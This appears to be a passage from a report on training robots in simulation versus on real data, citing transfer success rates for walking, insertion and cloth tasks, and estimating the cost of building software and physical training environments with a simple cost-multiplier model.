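The choice of vision model, the component that interprets camera images, can matter just as much, and tests in simulation can understate its effect. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid robot trained without any real data walked to objects and picked them up in 73.3% of real attempts. Switching to a different vision model lowered success in simulation from 67% to 42%, but the real robot then failed every attempt.

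More realism doesn't always help. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Truong and colleagues that robots can navigate real buildings better after training in a less detailed simulator. One possible reason is that a simpler simulator has fewer peculiarities for the policy to learn.

### Walking, soft objects and tight fits

Simulated training works well for walking. All five humanoid skills in *AGILE* (2026), including standing up and dancing, transferred to real robots, although the researchers judged this by watching, not by measuring the movements. In *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a robot trained only in simulation succeeded at 90% of forehand lifts and 70% of backhand lifts.

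Results vary more when the robot also has to handle an object. *HuGo* (2026) tested three policies on each of two such tasks. The best policies succeeded in 93.3% of real trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to their rates in simulation, but some of the others did noticeably worse than in simulation. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to locate everything, and few workplaces have one.

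Walking is probably easier to transfer from simulation to a real robot because the robot's body stays the same and the builder can measure it once. A robot that handles objects encounters new ones all the time, each with its own weight, shape and surface.

Even so, the evidence suggests that robots can learn to handle objects in simulation better than is often assumed. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports a 95% success rate on eight real insertion tasks after training on a single simulated one, and its policies worked with clearances as small as 0.02 mm. Such tight fits ought to be especially difficult, since an error of a fraction of a millimetre can jam a part. These parts are rigid, so the simulator doesn't have to model bending or stretching.

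Results with soft objects have varied much more. In *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026), a robot succeeded in 74% of real trials, and the main difficulty was that its depth camera became unreliable close to the cloth. *SimWeaver* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91.3% on a real robot across five tasks with garments, silk and a plastic bag, again without real training data. But when many of the same researchers tested six policies for FabricBench later that year, none folded a T-shirt in more than 36% of attempts, even in simulation. The two projects may have used different starting positions or definitions of success, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how well robots can fold laundry.

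Tests of the same policy in simulation and in a physical setup are more informative. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) describes a policy trained to steer instruments through blood vessels. It succeeded in 81% of attempts in simulation but only 23% in a physical model of the vessels. The researchers suggest that it failed because small errors built up over a long route. The policy did much better when clinicians supervised it.

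Robots usually succeed more often in simulation than in reality. In SO-101 Bench, every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. But rankings tend to carry over. SO-101 Bench's comparisons between policies held up on the real robot, and Hu and colleagues' six tasks had almost the same order of difficulty in simulation and in reality (a rank correlation of 0.94). Without simulated practice, the model they used failed every real trial, so all of its real successes on those tasks came from that practice.

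Accurate physics doesn't guarantee that a robot will learn the skill. In Hu and colleagues' simulator, the same policy flattened 82% of lightly folded T-shirts but only 12% of badly crumpled ones. A builder has to simulate the shirt realistically and also give the robot practice with many arrangements of it.

### Training on real data instead

Some roboticists expect robots to learn physical skills mainly from recordings of real work. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

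The 100,000 years are roughly how long a person would need to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video combined with a record of the commands that produced each movement, and the internet has almost none of that. Goldberg considers three other sources of real data:

- In teleoperation, a person controls the robot by hand while a computer records every movement. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of activity.
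- YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but no robot commands, and researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.
- Robots in service can record their own work. Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages.

Goldberg prefers to collect training data from robots in service. Companies would use conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough for one job, then use data from that job to teach it related ones. Waymo's robotaxis are an example of this approach.

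The 100,000-year figure overstates the problem. It is based on the assumption that robots need as much data as language models, which nobody has shown, and a fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would record that much in ten years. Lack of variety is the more serious obstacle. Data from ten thousand robots sorting parcels would be of little use for training a robot to do plumbing. Most industrial robots repeat the same movements all day, as Goldberg points out, and their owners save little of the data.

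Supporters of simulation blame past problems on poor simulators rather than simulation itself. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that coding agents can now build realistic simulators, which will improve as the agents do. Their evidence comes from simulation rather than real robots, so it doesn't settle the matter. The results on insertion and cloth, which came out after Goldberg's article, are stronger evidence for simulation. They are hard to reconcile with a general claim that simulated practice fails for handling objects.

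Simulated practice also takes less human time. According to *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person needs about 48 seconds to record each demonstration by teleoperation, so 2,000 demonstrations would take almost 27 hours. With the paper's simulation method, a person spends about a minute filming the task and scanning the objects. One graphics processor then generates 2,000 demonstrations, and the whole process takes about two and a half hours.

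A real demonstration may still be more useful than a simulated one. In *GASE* (2026), policies trained on 50 simulated episodes came within 10% of those trained on 50 real episodes. Simulation's main advantage is that it can supply many more demonstrations for the same human effort.

Simulation and data collection from working robots depend on each other. Builders need real measurements to make a simulator accurate, and a company may need to train its robot in simulation before it is good enough to put to work. If working robots become the main source of data, the cost of covering physical work will depend more on how many useful robots companies can deploy than on the price of a simulation.

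### Prices and build times

Some prices for software environments have been published. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A buyer can reuse a replica for later models. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive.

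These prices make more sense next to the cost of training. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that a single attempt at a task would soon use 500,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), at $15 per million. With 64 attempts in each training run and five runs, the computing for one task would cost

500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

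Mechanize argued that it would be wasteful to spend a lot on training with a badly made $100 task, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task. The company sells environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed. Barber and Denain later heard prices that were mostly lower.

There are no comparable prices for robotics simulations. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a review of how researchers build tests for robots, found that most papers don't report comparable budgets, working hours or computing time. It also suggests that automation shifts costs more than it removes them, because somebody has to check its output.

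The figures that do exist measure different things:

| What somebody built or bought | Reported cost or time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Website replica | About $20,000 | Sale price |
| Replica of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Sale price |
| One software task | $200 to $2,000 | Sale price |
| One desktop program, set up by hand | Often weeks | Expert labour |
| Real scene with seven objects, for a robot | $22.82 and about 7 hours | Automated reconstruction |
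| Invented indoor scene | $21.73 and about 7 hours | AI model use |
| New physics, such as welding or filleting | No comparable figure | – |

The prices of a website and a simulated room in this table cover different things, so the thousandfold gap between them doesn't measure the difference in cost. The website's price includes wages and the seller's profit, while the room's covers only an automated process. The room also comes without new physics, tasks or verifiers. Software replicas should be getting cheaper too, now that coding agents can write them.

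The two Gym-Anything projects offer the closest thing to a fair comparison. They used similar methods but produced 12,103 software tasks and only 200 physical ones. For each software program, an expensive AI agent wrote about five tasks, and a cheaper model used them as examples to write about 75 more. For the physical simulations, an agent developed each task and six others audited it. This suggests that a physical task takes considerably more work, but the task totals don't give a meaningful cost ratio because they also reflect what each team could afford and wanted to study.

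### How the cost multiplier affects the total

Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing ratio matters. Let d be the digital share of work, and suppose that covering a unit of physical work costs k times as much as covering a unit of digital work. If covering the whole economy at software prices would cost 1, the actual total is

total = d + k(1 − d)

The table compares Barnett's share of tasks (0.34) with Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's share of working time (rounded to 0.49):

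| k | Total if d = 0.34 | Total if d = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The total cost of simulation depends more on k, the cost of simulating physical work relative to the same amount of digital work, than on the disputed share of work that is digital. When k is 10, moving from the lower estimate of the digital share to the higher one reduces the total by about a fifth. Keeping the higher estimate and reducing k from 10 to 2 reduces the total by almost three quarters. When k is 10, physical work accounts for about 90% of the cost under either estimate, so better estimates of the digital share would do little to narrow the range of possible totals.

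The formula assumes that every unit of work needs the same number of environments, which may well be false. One simulation of tightening could serve mechanics, plumbers and assembly workers. In software, by contrast, Aggarwal and colleagues' small model transferred little of what it learned from one program to another. If physical work needed only a fifth as many environments per unit of work, a k of 10 would have the same effect as a k of 2. But if robots needed separate practice with every kind of fabric and fitting, the total would be higher than the table shows.

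A single multiplier also treats all physical work alike, although walking skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more easily than handling skills. By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings, sensing or moving about takes 14.8% of working time, and handling things takes 36.3%. If the first kind of work cost twice as much to simulate as software work and the second ten times as much, the total would be 0.489 + 2 × 0.148 + 10 × 0.363, or about 4.4, and handling would make up more than four fifths of it.
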